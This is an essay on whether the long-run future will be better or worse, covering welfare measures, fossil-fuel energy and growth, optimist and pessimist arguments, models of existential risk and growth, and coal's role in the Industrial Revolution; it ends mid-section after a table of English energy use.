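# Will the Future Be Better or Worse? Technology, Fossil-Fuel Growth and Climate in Long-Run Forecasts

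## What would count as the future getting better or worse?

Economists, philosophers, historians and climate scientists who make long-run forecasts of human welfare disagree about whether people in the coming decades and centuries will live better or worse than people do today. Some expect technology and incomes to keep improving. Others expect stagnation, a long period in which technology and income per head barely improve, or collapse, a rapid and lasting loss of most of a civilisation's population, production or institutions. Writers on the subject call the long-run path of welfare and capability a trajectory.

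Much of the disagreement is about energy. According to the *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), published yearly by the Energy Institute, the energy industry's professional body, world energy demand grew about sixfold over the past 75 years, while the world economy grew 14-fold and average life expectancy rose from 47 to 74 years. Coal, oil and gas supplied most of that energy, and in 2025 they still made up 86% of the total. These fuels are finite, so growth that depends on them may have to end. Burning them also warms the planet, which may make people poorer or, in the gloomiest views, cause civilisation to collapse. An optimist therefore has to believe that growth needs fossil fuels less than this record suggests, or that other sources can replace them in time, and also that the harm from warming will stay small compared with the gains.

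### What a forecast can be about

Most economic forecasts use GDP per head, which is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. Simon Kuznets, who helped design national income accounts, warned that people could infer little about a nation's welfare from its income. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP repeats the warning and proposes that governments publish 31 other indicators alongside GDP, on subjects such as health, security, trust and the state of nature. The group would keep GDP, and credits growth with indirectly helping to lengthen lives and cut infant deaths.

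North America shows that income can rise while health gets worse. Between 2000 and about 2020, by the group's figures, GDP per head there rose from about $43,000 to $54,000. Healthy life expectancy, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health, stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall even before the COVID-19 pandemic. Total life expectancy in the United States also fell, from a peak of just under 79 years in 2014 to below 76.5 in 2021, according to CBS News' *Life expectancy in U.S. hit record high of 79 years in 2024*. It then rose to a new record of 79 in the final 2024 figures, published in the CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). Americans therefore gained almost nothing in length of life over a decade in which their economy mostly grew. But anyone who extrapolated from 2021 would have mistaken the effects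 of a pandemic and an overdose epidemic for a lasting decline.

A forecaster could instead ask people how their lives are going. The Gallup World Poll has respondents place their life on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers for 2023–2025 with those for 2006–2010 in 136 countries and found significant gains in 79 and significant losses in 41. Among Western industrial countries, fifteen had significant drops and four had significant increases. In the paper's statistical model, a doubling of GDP per head goes with a rise of about 0.2 points on the ladder when health, social support and three other factors stay the same. Richer countries can also buy better health, so that figure probably leaves out part of what income does. Because the relationship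 is logarithmic, an extra thousand dollars goes with a much smaller rise in a rich country than in a poor one.

GDP per head and the ladder score are both averages, and an average takes no account of how many people there are to enjoy it. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, work out what happens to measured progress if the number of people counts as well. They start from total welfare, $W = N \cdot u(c)$, where $N$ is the number of people and $u(c)$ is the welfare each one gets from consumption $c$. If the growth of $W$ is put in the same units as the growth of consumption, it comes to

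$$v(c)\cdot g_N + g_c$$

where $g_N$ is population growth, $g_c$ is the growth of consumption per head, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. For the United States in 2006 they take the official value of a statistical life, $7.4 million, spread it over 40 remaining years to get $185,000 a year, and divide by consumption of $38,000 a head. The result is about 4.9. Across countries since 1960 the weight averages 2.7.

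Measuring total welfare instead of consumption per head changes how countries rank. Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per head rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30%. On total welfare, Mexico rises from the 36th percentile of countries to the 88th, and Japan falls to the 32nd. In a rich country where a year of life is worth five years of consumption, a population shrinking by 0.5% a year takes 2.5 percentage points off welfare growth, so total welfare would fall even if consumption per head rose by 2% a year.

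Whether that would be a worse future is a question for moral philosophy, and Adhami and colleagues do not claim to settle it. The total view implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could count as better than a smaller, flourishing one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. The average view also has a problem, because it implies that removing people whose lives are good but below average would be an improvement.

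Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) add other measures in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*. Some theories give priority to the worst off, and others value humanity's survival and flourishing regardless of population size or average income. If the suffering of farm animals counts (slaughterhouses killed an estimated 68 billion in 2012), the sum of welfare on Earth may already be negative, and economic growth that brought more factory farming could make it worse. Survival differs from the other measures because extinction is permanent, while a country can recover from a fall in income or health.

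### Compound growth

Small differences in growth rates become large differences in income, because each year's growth builds on the last. If income per head starts at $Y_0$ and grows at a rate $g$ for $T$ years, it ends at

$$Y_T = Y_0(1+g)^T.$$

Growth of 2% a year for 75 years, roughly the time left in this century, multiplies income by $1.02^{75}$, or about 4.4. That rate is close to the average of 2.1% a year at which consumption per head grew from 1960 to 2019 in the 101 countries that Adhami and colleagues studied. Growth of 1% would multiply income by only 2.1. A one-off loss of a tenth of income, with 2% growth before and after it, would still leave people about four times as rich as they are now. A forecaster judging how much a setback matters should therefore first ask whether it lowers income once or slows its growth.

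### Energy, in the units people use

Energy statistics can measure the same flow of energy at several stages from extraction to use. Primary energy is the energy in a resource before it is transformed, such as coal arriving at a power station. Useful energy is the heat, motion or light that the user finally gets. A petrol car loses 64% to 75% of the energy in its fuel, while an electric car loses 15% to 20% of the energy in its charge, according to Our World in Data's *Primary, secondary, final, and useful energy* (2022). Worldwide, roughly two-thirds of primary energy is lost as waste heat before it does anything useful, according to Evans and Nam's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026).

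Fossil fuels made up 86.2% of world primary energy in 2025, a record low share, although the world burned more coal, oil and gas than ever before. The share depends on how statisticians count energy. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, give the example of a country that gets one unit of electricity each from coal, gas and solar panels. The coal plant burns about three units of fuel to make its unit and the gas plant about two, while the solar panels' output is counted as it is. Coal then makes up half of primary energy, gas a third and solar a sixth, though each supplies the same amount of electricity. The Energy Institute used to correct for this by multiplying the output of renewables by about 2.5, but it recently stopped. The 86% is therefore a fair guide to how much fuel the world burns, but it overstates how much useful energy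 other sources would have to supply if the fuel ran out.

The world uses a little over 600 exajoules of energy a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). A watt is one joule per second and a terawatt is a trillion watts, so this is about 19 terawatts on average. Divided among some eight billion people, that is more than two kilowatts each, about what an electric kettle draws while it boils.

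Energy intensity, the energy an economy uses per unit of GDP, has fallen a long way. If energy demand rose sixfold while the economy grew 14-fold, the world now uses about 43% as much energy per dollar of output as it did 75 years ago, a decline of a little over 1% a year. Energy use still rose because the economy grew faster than intensity fell.

### Where the path could lead

Baum and colleagues sort the possible futures of civilisation into four types. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly recognisable to people today. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events severely harm it, up to and including extinction. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put it on a different course. On an astronomical trajectory, it spreads beyond Earth. The types can overlap, since a breakthrough could cause a catastrophe.

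A decade earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had similarly divided scenarios into four families in *The Future of Humanity* (2009): extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds. A plateau is a lasting levelling-off near or somewhat above today's level. Bostrom uses posthumanity to mean a level of technological or economic development that would radically change the human condition, for instance through enormously longer lives, whether or not anyone alters human biology. He separates extinction from recurrent collapse, both of which Baum and colleagues group under catastrophe, and has no separate family for the settlement of space.

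Neither work expects present conditions to last indefinitely. Bostrom's first reason is that it would be a strange coincidence if humanity had reached its final condition just now, in the middle of the fastest change in its recorded history. Stasis would also break abruptly with the trend. Bostrom calculated in 2007 that the world economy would be almost 50 times larger by 2100 if it kept up the pace of the previous half-century. Continued growth and an unchanged way of life are therefore conflicting forecasts, although people often call both "business as usual".

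A plateau somewhat above today's level is harder to dismiss, and Bostrom considers what could cause one. Physical law does not seem to forbid further development. Difficulty alone would only delay it, provided that people can do the work one step at a time. A decision to stop would have to bind every country for tens of thousands of years. But the argument assumes that research does not effectively cease. It might cease in a civilisation with too little energy to support scientists and laboratories, which is one way the end of fossil fuels could matter far beyond its effect on incomes.

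Bostrom's other argument is that civilisation is unlikely to stay in its present condition over the very long run, if each century brings some chance that it either dies out or breaks through to a different condition. If that chance were 1%, the chance of still being in the present condition would be about 37% after ten thousand years and less than one in 20,000 after a hundred thousand. The argument fails only if the chance of leaving shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which Bostrom allows could happen, for example under a very stable political system with great powers of surveillance.

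Baum and colleagues reach the same view mostly from natural history and the human past. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, mass extinctions have been frequent on that timescale, and agriculture and industry have already transformed human life. They concede that they may underestimate how durable the present order is, but think they are at least as likely to overestimate it, because people tend to see the system they live in as durable. None of this favours a good outcome over a bad one. The conclusion also depends on how one defines the status quo, and Baum and colleagues admit that it is debatable whether today's civilisation is a continuation of even the one that existed thirty years ago.

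### This century and the millennia after it

The case against permanence is strong over a hundred thousand years but much weaker over seventy-five. Most work in economics and demography covers the coming decades, often by extending current trends. Baum and colleagues compare this to a drunk who searches for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. Forecasts sometimes get easier with distance, however. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to predict, but who will certainly be at her destination after five. Similarly, astronomers can say more about the Earth in five billion years than economists can about incomes in 2090.

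People who argue about the future often have different time horizons in mind without noticing. Someone who expects incomes to quadruple by 2100 and someone who thinks industrial civilisation cannot last ten thousand years may both be right. The choice of horizon also changes how bad an event looks. A pandemic that killed 95% of humanity would be the worst event in history by any measure of this century's welfare, but Bostrom classes it as potentially recoverable. He reserves the term existential disaster for events that destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

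Over this century, fossil fuels affect how fast incomes grow and how much damage warming does. Their effects on the climate will last much longer. According to projections that Baum and colleagues cite, greenhouse gas emissions will prolong the present warm interval between ice ages by 30,000 to 500,000 years.

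## Does past progress give reason to expect more of it?

Optimists about the coming decades base their case mostly on the past two centuries, in which people's lives became longer, richer and healthier by almost every measure that statisticians have tracked.

### The record since 1800

The child mortality figures in the table come from Parrou and Kraus's *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled* (2026), an analysis for the campaign group ONE. The poverty figures since 1950 come from Mahler's *Extreme Poverty* (2026), written for the World Bank. The income figures come from the Maddison Project, in which economic historians reconstruct past national incomes.

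| World | About 1800 | 1950 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who die before age five | more than 2 in 5 | nearly 1 in 4 | 1 in 27 |
| Life expectancy at birth | under 30 years | 47 years | 74 years |
| People living on less than $3 a day | roughly 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Adults who can read | about 1 in 10 | just over half | nearly 9 in 10 |
| GDP per head, in 2011 dollars | about $1,100 | about $3,300 | over $16,000 |

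The older figures rest on thin evidence. Few countries registered births and deaths in 1800, so demographers work from parish registers and the records of a handful of European states, and make assumptions about everywhere else. Historians often estimate literacy by counting how many people signed a marriage register instead of making a mark. Mahler has no household surveys for many countries and years, and fills the gaps by assuming a fixed link between national economic growth and the incomes of the poor. The 80% poverty figure for 1800 is even rougher, because historians reach it with other poverty lines.

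Modern data have errors too. When the World Bank added one household survey from Pakistan in March 2026, its estimate of the 2024 poverty rate for the region that includes Pakistan, Afghanistan, the Middle East and North Africa rose from 11.8% to 14.4%, an extra 21 million people. But errors of this size could not reverse the long trends. Even if only 30% of children died before age five in 1800, rather than the estimated figure of more than 40%, the rate would still have fallen to about an eighth of that level.

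Critics object more to how optimists read the numbers. The Consilience Project, an online publication about risks to civilisation, correctly notes that about as many people live in extreme poverty today as in 1800. About 800 million people did then, four-fifths of the world's population, and the World Bank (2026) counted 824 million in 2024. But the number of people above the line has grown from about 200 million to more than seven billion. The Consilience Project also claims that poverty has hardly fallen in thirty years if the line is $6.85 a day. That is true of the number of people below that line, about 3.5 billion, but their share of the population fell from about two-thirds to less than half.

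The Consilience Project similarly points out that much of the rise in life expectancy comes from fewer deaths in infancy. People who survived childhood in the past often reached old age. But adults also live longer now. A fifty-year-old in England and Wales could expect to live to about 71 in 1841 and can expect to live to about 83 today. The criticism is stronger for education. Literacy and school attendance have risen nearly everywhere, but scores in reading, mathematics and science have fallen in the United States, Germany and France, and the Consilience Project cites long-term studies that found the quality of education stagnant or declining across much of the developing world.

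### The slowdown

Most of these trends slowed before 2020, and the pandemic then temporarily reversed several of them. The decline in child mortality has slowed by more than 60% since 2015, according to the WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026). The UN's expert group on the subject estimates in *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024, and projects another 27.3 million deaths between 2025 and 2030 if the rate keeps falling at its current pace. The Gates Foundation's *Three takeaways from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projects that deaths will rise in 2025, to 4.8 million, for the first time in a generation. (The foundation uses a different series from the UN's, with a lower figure for 2024.) Parrou and Kraus cite projections that account for deep cuts in health aid, in which the global rate barely falls from here.

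World life expectancy fell by more than a year and a half between 2019 and 2021, but had passed its old peak by 2023. Poverty rates took longer to recover. In sub-Saharan Africa the rate rose by two percentage points during the pandemic and returned to its earlier level only in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*. The worldwide rate has fallen by just three points since 2015. The pandemic cannot explain all of this slow progress, since *Beyond the Headcount*, by Nguyen, Yonzan and colleagues, dates the slowdown in poverty reduction to 2013.

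Mahler's explanation is that the countries that escaped poverty fastest, above all China, have few extremely poor people left, so they can no longer lower the world rate. About half of the world's poor now live in eight countries, and poverty has risen over the past decade in five of them (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Mozambique, Pakistan and Sudan). If every country stays on its present path, the global rate will rise from about 10% to about 15% by 2050, which means 600 million more people in extreme poverty. Part of the rise comes from population growth, which is nearly 2.5% a year in countries where more than a tenth of people are extremely poor and 0.5% in the rest. The world rate could therefore rise even if the rate fell in every country.

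The world curve fell steeply because a few very large countries grew very fast, but its future depends on a different set of countries. Of the 43 countries that Mahler does not expect to reach 10% by 2050, 33 suffer from conflict, poor economic management or serious corruption. Rwanda shows that a country with such a past can still make progress. According to Parrou and Kraus, it cut child mortality from 184 to 38 deaths per thousand births after 2000, with 58,000 trained community health workers, four in every village.

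The slowdown reaches beyond poverty and health. In the World Bank's *Atlas of Global Development* (2026), progress is the slowest on record for 15 of 26 indicators. Lichtenberg's *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (2026) reports that the Bank expects the world economy to grow by only 2.5% in 2026, the weakest rate outside a recession in nearly 20 years. Population grows by a little under 1% a year, so income per head would still rise by more than 1.5%. That is slower than the average since 1950, which was above 2%, but faster than the average since 1820, which was about 1.3%, so whether it looks like stagnation depends on how far back the comparison goes.

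### The optimists' inference

The human ecologist Alf Hornborg, a critic, gives the name New Optimists in *Confronting Mainstream Notions of Progress* (2019) to three authors who often cite each other. They are Hans Rosling, a Swedish physician who wrote *Factfulness*, the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote *Enlightenment Now*, and the writer Johan Norberg, who wrote *Progress*. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, makes a more ambitious case in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. They do not all argue in the same way, but the common core comes to this:

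1. Living conditions have improved for two centuries, on many measures and in most countries.
2. A worsening problem raises the reward for solving it, so people put more effort into solutions.
3. Knowledge accumulates, because each generation inherits what earlier ones found out.
4. These causes will go on working, and nothing new will outweigh them.
5. Living conditions will therefore probably go on improving.

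Optimists seldom spell out the assumption that the causes will go on working, although the conclusion does not follow without it.

Past progress has been impressively broad, but that breadth is weaker evidence than it looks because child survival, literacy and income did not improve independently. They rose together partly because they share causes, such as cheap energy, scientific medicine and growing tax revenue. If one of those causes failed, progress on many measures could slow or reverse at once. So a forecaster needs to know why the trend happened as well as how long it lasted.

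The claim about incentives has good support where the people who have a problem can pay or vote for a solution, which is partly why predictions that the world would run out of particular resources have repeatedly failed. The claim has much less support where the victims are poor or the harm is hard to see. Rehydration salts and zinc prevent deaths from diarrhoea and cost a few cents, but large numbers of small children still die of it. The Consilience Project's example of hidden harm is leaded petrol. Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and the last country to ban leaded petrol for ordinary cars did so in 2021. The Consilience Project cites an estimate that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019.

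People have sometimes lost knowledge. The Antikythera mechanism, a geared bronze device that predicted eclipses more than two thousand years ago, had no equal for about 1,500 years, and builders did not rediscover Roman concrete until the eighteenth century. Printing and digital copying make such losses much less likely now, short of a general collapse. But retaining knowledge only keeps capability from falling, and does not determine how fast it rises. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher reports a complaint from Michael Keary, a critic of climate models, that modellers assume smooth technological improvement when the real history is uneven and full of luck.

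Crawford's own forecast is conditional. In *What if humans mastered every aspect of nature*, a chapter of the manifesto, Crawford reasons that people today are poor by the standards of the future "if exponential growth continues", as the people of 1800 are poor by ours. The chapter describes cures for all disease and for ageing, and energy cheap enough to end water shortages by desalinating seawater. But Crawford notes that energy use per person in the United States and Europe has been flat since the early 1970s, and counts this as a sign of economic stagnation. An optimist who thinks energy is what most enables growth therefore cannot treat the past fifty years in rich countries as a continuation of the earlier trend.

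### What techno-optimism must assume

Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that good outweighs bad, now or in the future, and that technology is a large part of the reason. Anyone who defends it needs four premises: facts about the present or the future, values by which to judge them, an evaluation that the good outweighs the bad by those values, and a claim that technology plays a large part in bringing this about.

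Improvement alone does not satisfy this definition. Danaher imagines a future identical to the present except that everyone gets an extra ice cream each week. That future is better, but if the present is bad on balance, the ice cream gives nobody a reason for optimism. The record since 1800 shows enormous improvement, but whether good now outweighs bad depends on which goods and bads one counts.

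Optimists reply with a strategy that Danaher calls pluralistic overwhelm. They list many values and show gains on all of them, as Pinker does with life expectancy, hunger, rights, democracy, happiness and others. A critic must then either accept that things have gone well or find a value that Pinker left out. The strategy works against someone who thinks income is overrated, but it fails if a critic finds an important missing value that has got worse, as several say they have.

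A different objection is that people get used to a higher standard of living, want more, and feel no better than before. Crawford half concedes this when he writes that people in 1800 with enough food, water and firewood felt they were doing fine. If they did, optimists cannot base their case on how people feel about their lives. Danaher answers that adaptation affects subjective satisfaction, while a longer life or a child who survives is a gain even for people who have come to expect it. That seems right, and it means that improvements in health are the strongest evidence of past progress. His answer also fits the finding by Helliwell and colleagues that answers on the ladder of life rise only slowly with income.

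The hardest premise to defend is the one about future facts. Danaher concedes that nobody can reliably predict technology more than a few years ahead. He concludes that strong techno-optimism, the belief that good will certainly or very probably outweigh bad by a wide margin, is indefensible, and adds that pessimists have the same problem. That leaves a modest view, that a good future is possible and depends on what people do together, including the institutions they build for choosing among inventions. Markets, elections, scientific journals and regulators all select ideas, but none selects specifically for those that help good prevail.

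Danaher then argues that people should cultivate optimism because it makes success more likely. The evidence is about individuals, such as patients with HIV or breast cancer, who tended to do better if they believed they could influence the outcome. This is weak evidence about a whole civilisation, where optimism might equally persuade voters that somebody else will deal with a problem. Danaher recognises this danger and insists that belief must come with action. The argument gives people a reason to act as if progress will continue, but it does not raise the probability that a detached forecaster should assign to continued progress.

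### The pessimists' inferences

Pessimists have several separate arguments, and each needs something different to succeed.

One is that two centuries are a short sample. Modern growth covers less than a thousandth of the 300,000 years or so for which *Homo sapiens* has existed. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule in 1993 for cases where one knows only how long something has lasted. If the present is a random moment in its whole duration, the chance that it will last at least another $T$ years, after lasting $t$ years already, is

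$$\frac{t}{t+T}.$$

With $t = 200$, the rule gives sustained growth about a 73% chance of lasting another 75 years, a 17% chance of lasting another thousand and a 2% chance of lasting another ten thousand. It ignores everything else known about growth, so these numbers are only a starting point. By these estimates, the short record is a reason to doubt that growth will last another thousand years, but it is not enough on its own to expect growth to end this century.

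Another argument is that our survival so far cannot show that the danger was small, because any observer would see a past without human extinction, however great the danger was. If a catastrophe had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be looking back on it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that survival biases the evidence in this way. On a view like his, our survival is evidence of low risk, because we were more likely to survive if the risk was low.

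The dispute matters little for recent dangers. If the yearly risk of extinction since 1945 was 0.1%, the chance of surviving 81 years was about 92%, compared with 44% if the risk was 1%. So even if survival counts as evidence, it favours the lower figure by only about two to one, which is very weak support for a claim about centuries of safety. The selection effect also applies only to events that leave no witnesses. A war or plague that killed a fifth of humanity would have left many witnesses, so the absence of one since 1945 does count as evidence. The selection effect casts no doubt on the fall in child deaths either.

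A third argument is that destructive power grows along with productive power. The Consilience Project argues that today's worst problems, such as climate change and the threat of nuclear war, are side effects of solutions to earlier problems. Its main example is the process for making artificial fertiliser that Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed between 1909 and 1913. Without it, almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist. The Consilience Project also lists polluted soils, heavier pesticide use and poorer diets among the results. Even with these harms counted, fertiliser still looks very beneficial for human beings. The argument is strongest where one failure could cancel all previous gains, as a large nuclear war might. A pessimistic conclusion also requires evidence that defences and safeguards will grow more slowly than the dangers. Asbestos, thalidomide and leaded petrol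 are mixed evidence on this, since societies did restrict all three, though often late.

The last argument is that optimists leave out the harm to other species. The Consilience Project holds that progress has done almost nothing but harm to nonhuman life. For farm animals this is hard to dismiss, since tens of billions are slaughtered every year. For wild animals it is disputed. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested in *What We Owe the Future* that many wild animals may have lives worse than not existing at all, in which case the spread of humanity has spared animals a good deal of suffering. The philosopher Rupert Read and a co-author strongly disagree in *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*. They accuse MacAskill of treating nature as having no value of its own, and they would let much of the Earth go wild again. Depending on which view one accepts, the loss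 of wildlife is one of the largest costs of growth or possibly a gain.

After decades of studying why the world economy produces so much inequality and environmental damage, Hornborg finds it puzzling that anyone trusts technology and markets to repair them. The World Bank's newest work gives his doubts some support. According to *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, average consumption has risen 70% since 1990, while people in extreme poverty have seen little improvement. Part of that gap comes from the definition of extreme poverty, because anyone whose consumption rose above $3 a day left the group. Still, growth elsewhere has left behind those who remain in it.

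Read and his co-author also attack the forecast. MacAskill expected the average person to be five times richer by 2100, which is roughly what growth of 2% a year would produce. They reply that civilisation may be close to a crash, and that carrying on as now would cause one. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* also argues that endless growth runs into physical limits. If they are right, the gains since 1800 were made by leaving later generations worse off, and more growth of the same kind would make things worse. But showing this takes evidence about energy, materials and climate. Moral objections to growth are not enough, because a harmful and unjust process can go on for a long time.

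### Does faster growth make catastrophe more likely?

If technology is dangerous, it seems obvious that slower growth must be safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell showed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that this depends on what one compares it with. Let $A$ stand for the level of technology and $\delta(A)$ for the chance, in any one year at that level, of an existential disaster in Bostrom's sense. The probability of never suffering one is

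$$S = \exp\left(-\int \delta(A_t)\,dt\right) = \exp\left(-\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA\right),$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology advances. The second form adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years. At each level the danger is divided by the speed, because a civilisation that moves faster spends less time there.

Suppose civilisation must pass through a dangerous period of technological development, with a 0.1% risk of destruction each year, before it becomes safe. The chance of getting through is about 82% if the period lasts 200 years, and about 90% if faster growth shortens it to 100. If growth stops halfway, the risk continues because existing dangers such as nuclear weapons remain. The chance of surviving another thousand years is then 37%, and of surviving five thousand less than 1%. This is why MacAskill and others fear stagnation, a worry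 The New Republic treats as eccentric.

The result changes if inventing is itself dangerous, perhaps because new experiments are risky or because people deploy inventions before understanding them. If doubling the speed of progress also doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same because the danger lasts half as long. If it quadruples the yearly risk, the chance of survival in the example falls from 82% to 67%. Faster growth also raises cumulative risk if slower growth would have stopped at a safe level, before the dangerous technologies arrived. That comparison may have been relevant in 1930, but it is of little use now that nuclear weapons exist.

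Aschenbrenner and Trammell add a second effect, through policy. Suppose a society can give up some of its potential consumption for safety, for example by leaving a dangerous technology unused. If it keeps a share $x$, consumption is $C = Ax$ and the yearly risk is

$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}.$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is a constant, $\alpha$ measures how quickly technology raises the danger and $\beta$ how strongly sacrifice reduces it. A planner would give up consumption until the last bit sacrificed was worth as much as the safety it bought. Let $\gamma$ measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Once the planner starts to make sacrifices, the best policy in a rich society makes risk change with technology approximately as

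$$\delta \propto A^{-\frac{(\beta-\alpha)(\gamma-1)}{\beta+\gamma-1}}.$$

Risk therefore falls as technology advances if $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. This means that giving up consumption must reduce risk more strongly than new technology raises it, and that extra consumption must lose its value fairly fast. As people get richer, they then have less to lose by giving up some consumption and more to lose by dying. Until society is rich enough for that sacrifice to be worthwhile, risk rises with technology. Economists call a path that rises and then falls a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality followed this pattern as countries developed. Faster growth makes the decline in risk start sooner.

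The same formula gives the size of the sacrifice the policy requires. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 2$, each doubling of technology lowers the yearly risk by about a fifth and raises consumption by about a quarter, but reduces the share of potential consumption that people keep by more than a third. After ten doublings, people would consume ten times as much as when the sacrifices began, while giving up 99% of what they could have consumed. Other values give smaller sacrifices, and nobody has measured these parameters for existential risks.

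The planner is also idealised. A real government bears the whole cost of restraint but gets only a share of the benefit, since most of the people it protects live in other countries or are not yet born. Regulators also need time to understand a hazard, as the century of leaded petrol use shows, and if that delay does not shrink, faster progress means that more new hazards arrive in the meantime. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that a bad enough policy failure, or a large enough risk from acceleration itself, would reverse their conclusion. The model therefore shows that growth need not raise the total risk, but it does not show that growth is now lowering it.

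### Does richer mean better?

A forecast that civilisation will survive and grow rich does not show that the future will be good. MacAskill makes this point in the *Better Futures* essays (2025), which shift the emphasis from avoiding catastrophe to improving the worlds in which people do avoid it. One can write the expected value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by how good the future would be if people survived, on a scale where 100% is about the best they could achieve. In MacAskill's illustration, the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future reaches 10% of its potential. Removing every risk of catastrophe would add 2 percentage points to the total ($0.2 \times 0.1$), while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72 ($0.8 \times 0.9$), or 36 times as much.

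The result of that sum depends mostly on the 10% figure. MacAskill puts it that low because a civilisation could be peaceful, rich and free and still lose most of the value within reach through one moral mistake, for instance about the treatment of animals. If the value of the future is the product of several such factors, a society that got five of them half right would achieve only about 3% of what was possible. Wealth does not reliably correct moral mistakes. Britain and France built up an enormous slave trade while growing richer, and people have generally eaten more factory-farmed meat as their incomes rose.

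On the other hand, richer countries have generally been quicker to extend schooling and political rights to women, and people with secure lives can more easily care about strangers. One can also reject the scale. If a long, healthy and free life for everyone is nearly as good as things can get, then growth of the kind seen since 1800 would take humanity most of the way there, provided it reached the poor and did not harm animals.

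Danaher would also reject MacAskill's standard as a test of optimism, because it could class someone as a pessimist for thinking that the world was going very well but could have gone better. Danaher's standard requires only that the good clearly outweigh the bad. A future with incomes four times today's and almost no child deaths might easily meet that standard for humans, but fail it if the animals raised to feed them count for much.

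## Did coal cause modern economic growth?

Whether the gains of the past two centuries will continue depends partly on what caused them. Until the eighteenth century, income per head rose slowly if at all, and extra output mostly went to feed extra people. Sustained growth began in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, from about the 1760s to the mid-nineteenth century, as Britain was becoming the first country to get nearly all its energy from coal. Historians disagree about whether coal caused the growth, sped it up or was just the fuel available. If the growth came mainly from knowledge, it has a better chance of continuing without coal.

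### An economy that lives off its plants

The economic historian E. A. Wrigley made the best-known case for coal. In an article for VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, he argues roughly as follows.

1. All production and all transport take energy.
2. Before coal, nearly all of that energy came from plants. People ate food, draught animals ate fodder, and burning wood supplied the heat. Wind and water added little.
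3. Plants need land, and they capture less than 0.5% of the energy in sunlight. A country with a fixed area therefore has a limited supply of energy each year.
4. When production expands, its different uses of land compete. More sheep leave less room for corn, and more iron requires more woodland for charcoal. Farmers have to work poorer soil, or work good soil harder, so each extra worker or tool adds less until growth stops.
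5. Coal is what remains of plants that grew over millions of years. A society that burns it can draw on that store as well as on the yearly harvest, so land no longer limits its energy.

Adam Smith and David Ricardo had reached the fourth step and concluded that growth must end with low wages and low profits, but they did not foresee the fifth. Iron production shows how much difference it made. British ironworks produced about 2.5 million tonnes in 1850. With half of Britain's land under trees, ironworks using charcoal could have produced at most 1.25 million tonnes, according to an estimate quoted by the Economics Observatory, a British economics website.

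Coal replaced wood first where the fuel did not touch the product, as in heating salt pans and dye vats. Smelting iron with coal was harder because impurities in the coal spoiled the metal. In 1709 Abraham Darby found a way to smelt iron with coke, a purified form of coal. But motion still came almost entirely from muscle, and feeding more horses would have required more land. *Energy consumption* (Wrigley 2016) therefore counts the Industrial Revolution as complete only once steam engines could do a wide range of work. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and James Watt's improved engine was in commercial use by 1776. Steam supplied about a fifth of the mechanical power installed in Britain in 1800, just under half in 1830 and nine-tenths in 1870, according to figures quoted in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke 2014).

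The table gives annual energy use per person in England and Wales, in gigajoules (billions of joules). The figures come from the historian Paul Warde, as reported in Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010). The muscle column counts the food and fodder that people and draught animals ate.

| Years | Muscle | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
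| 1561–70 | 10.6 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| 1650–59 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 20.3 |
| 1700–09 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 29.6 |
| 1750–59 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 21.4 | 35.1 |
| 1800–09 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 41.4 | 52.3 |
| 1850–59 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 88.8 | 96.5 |

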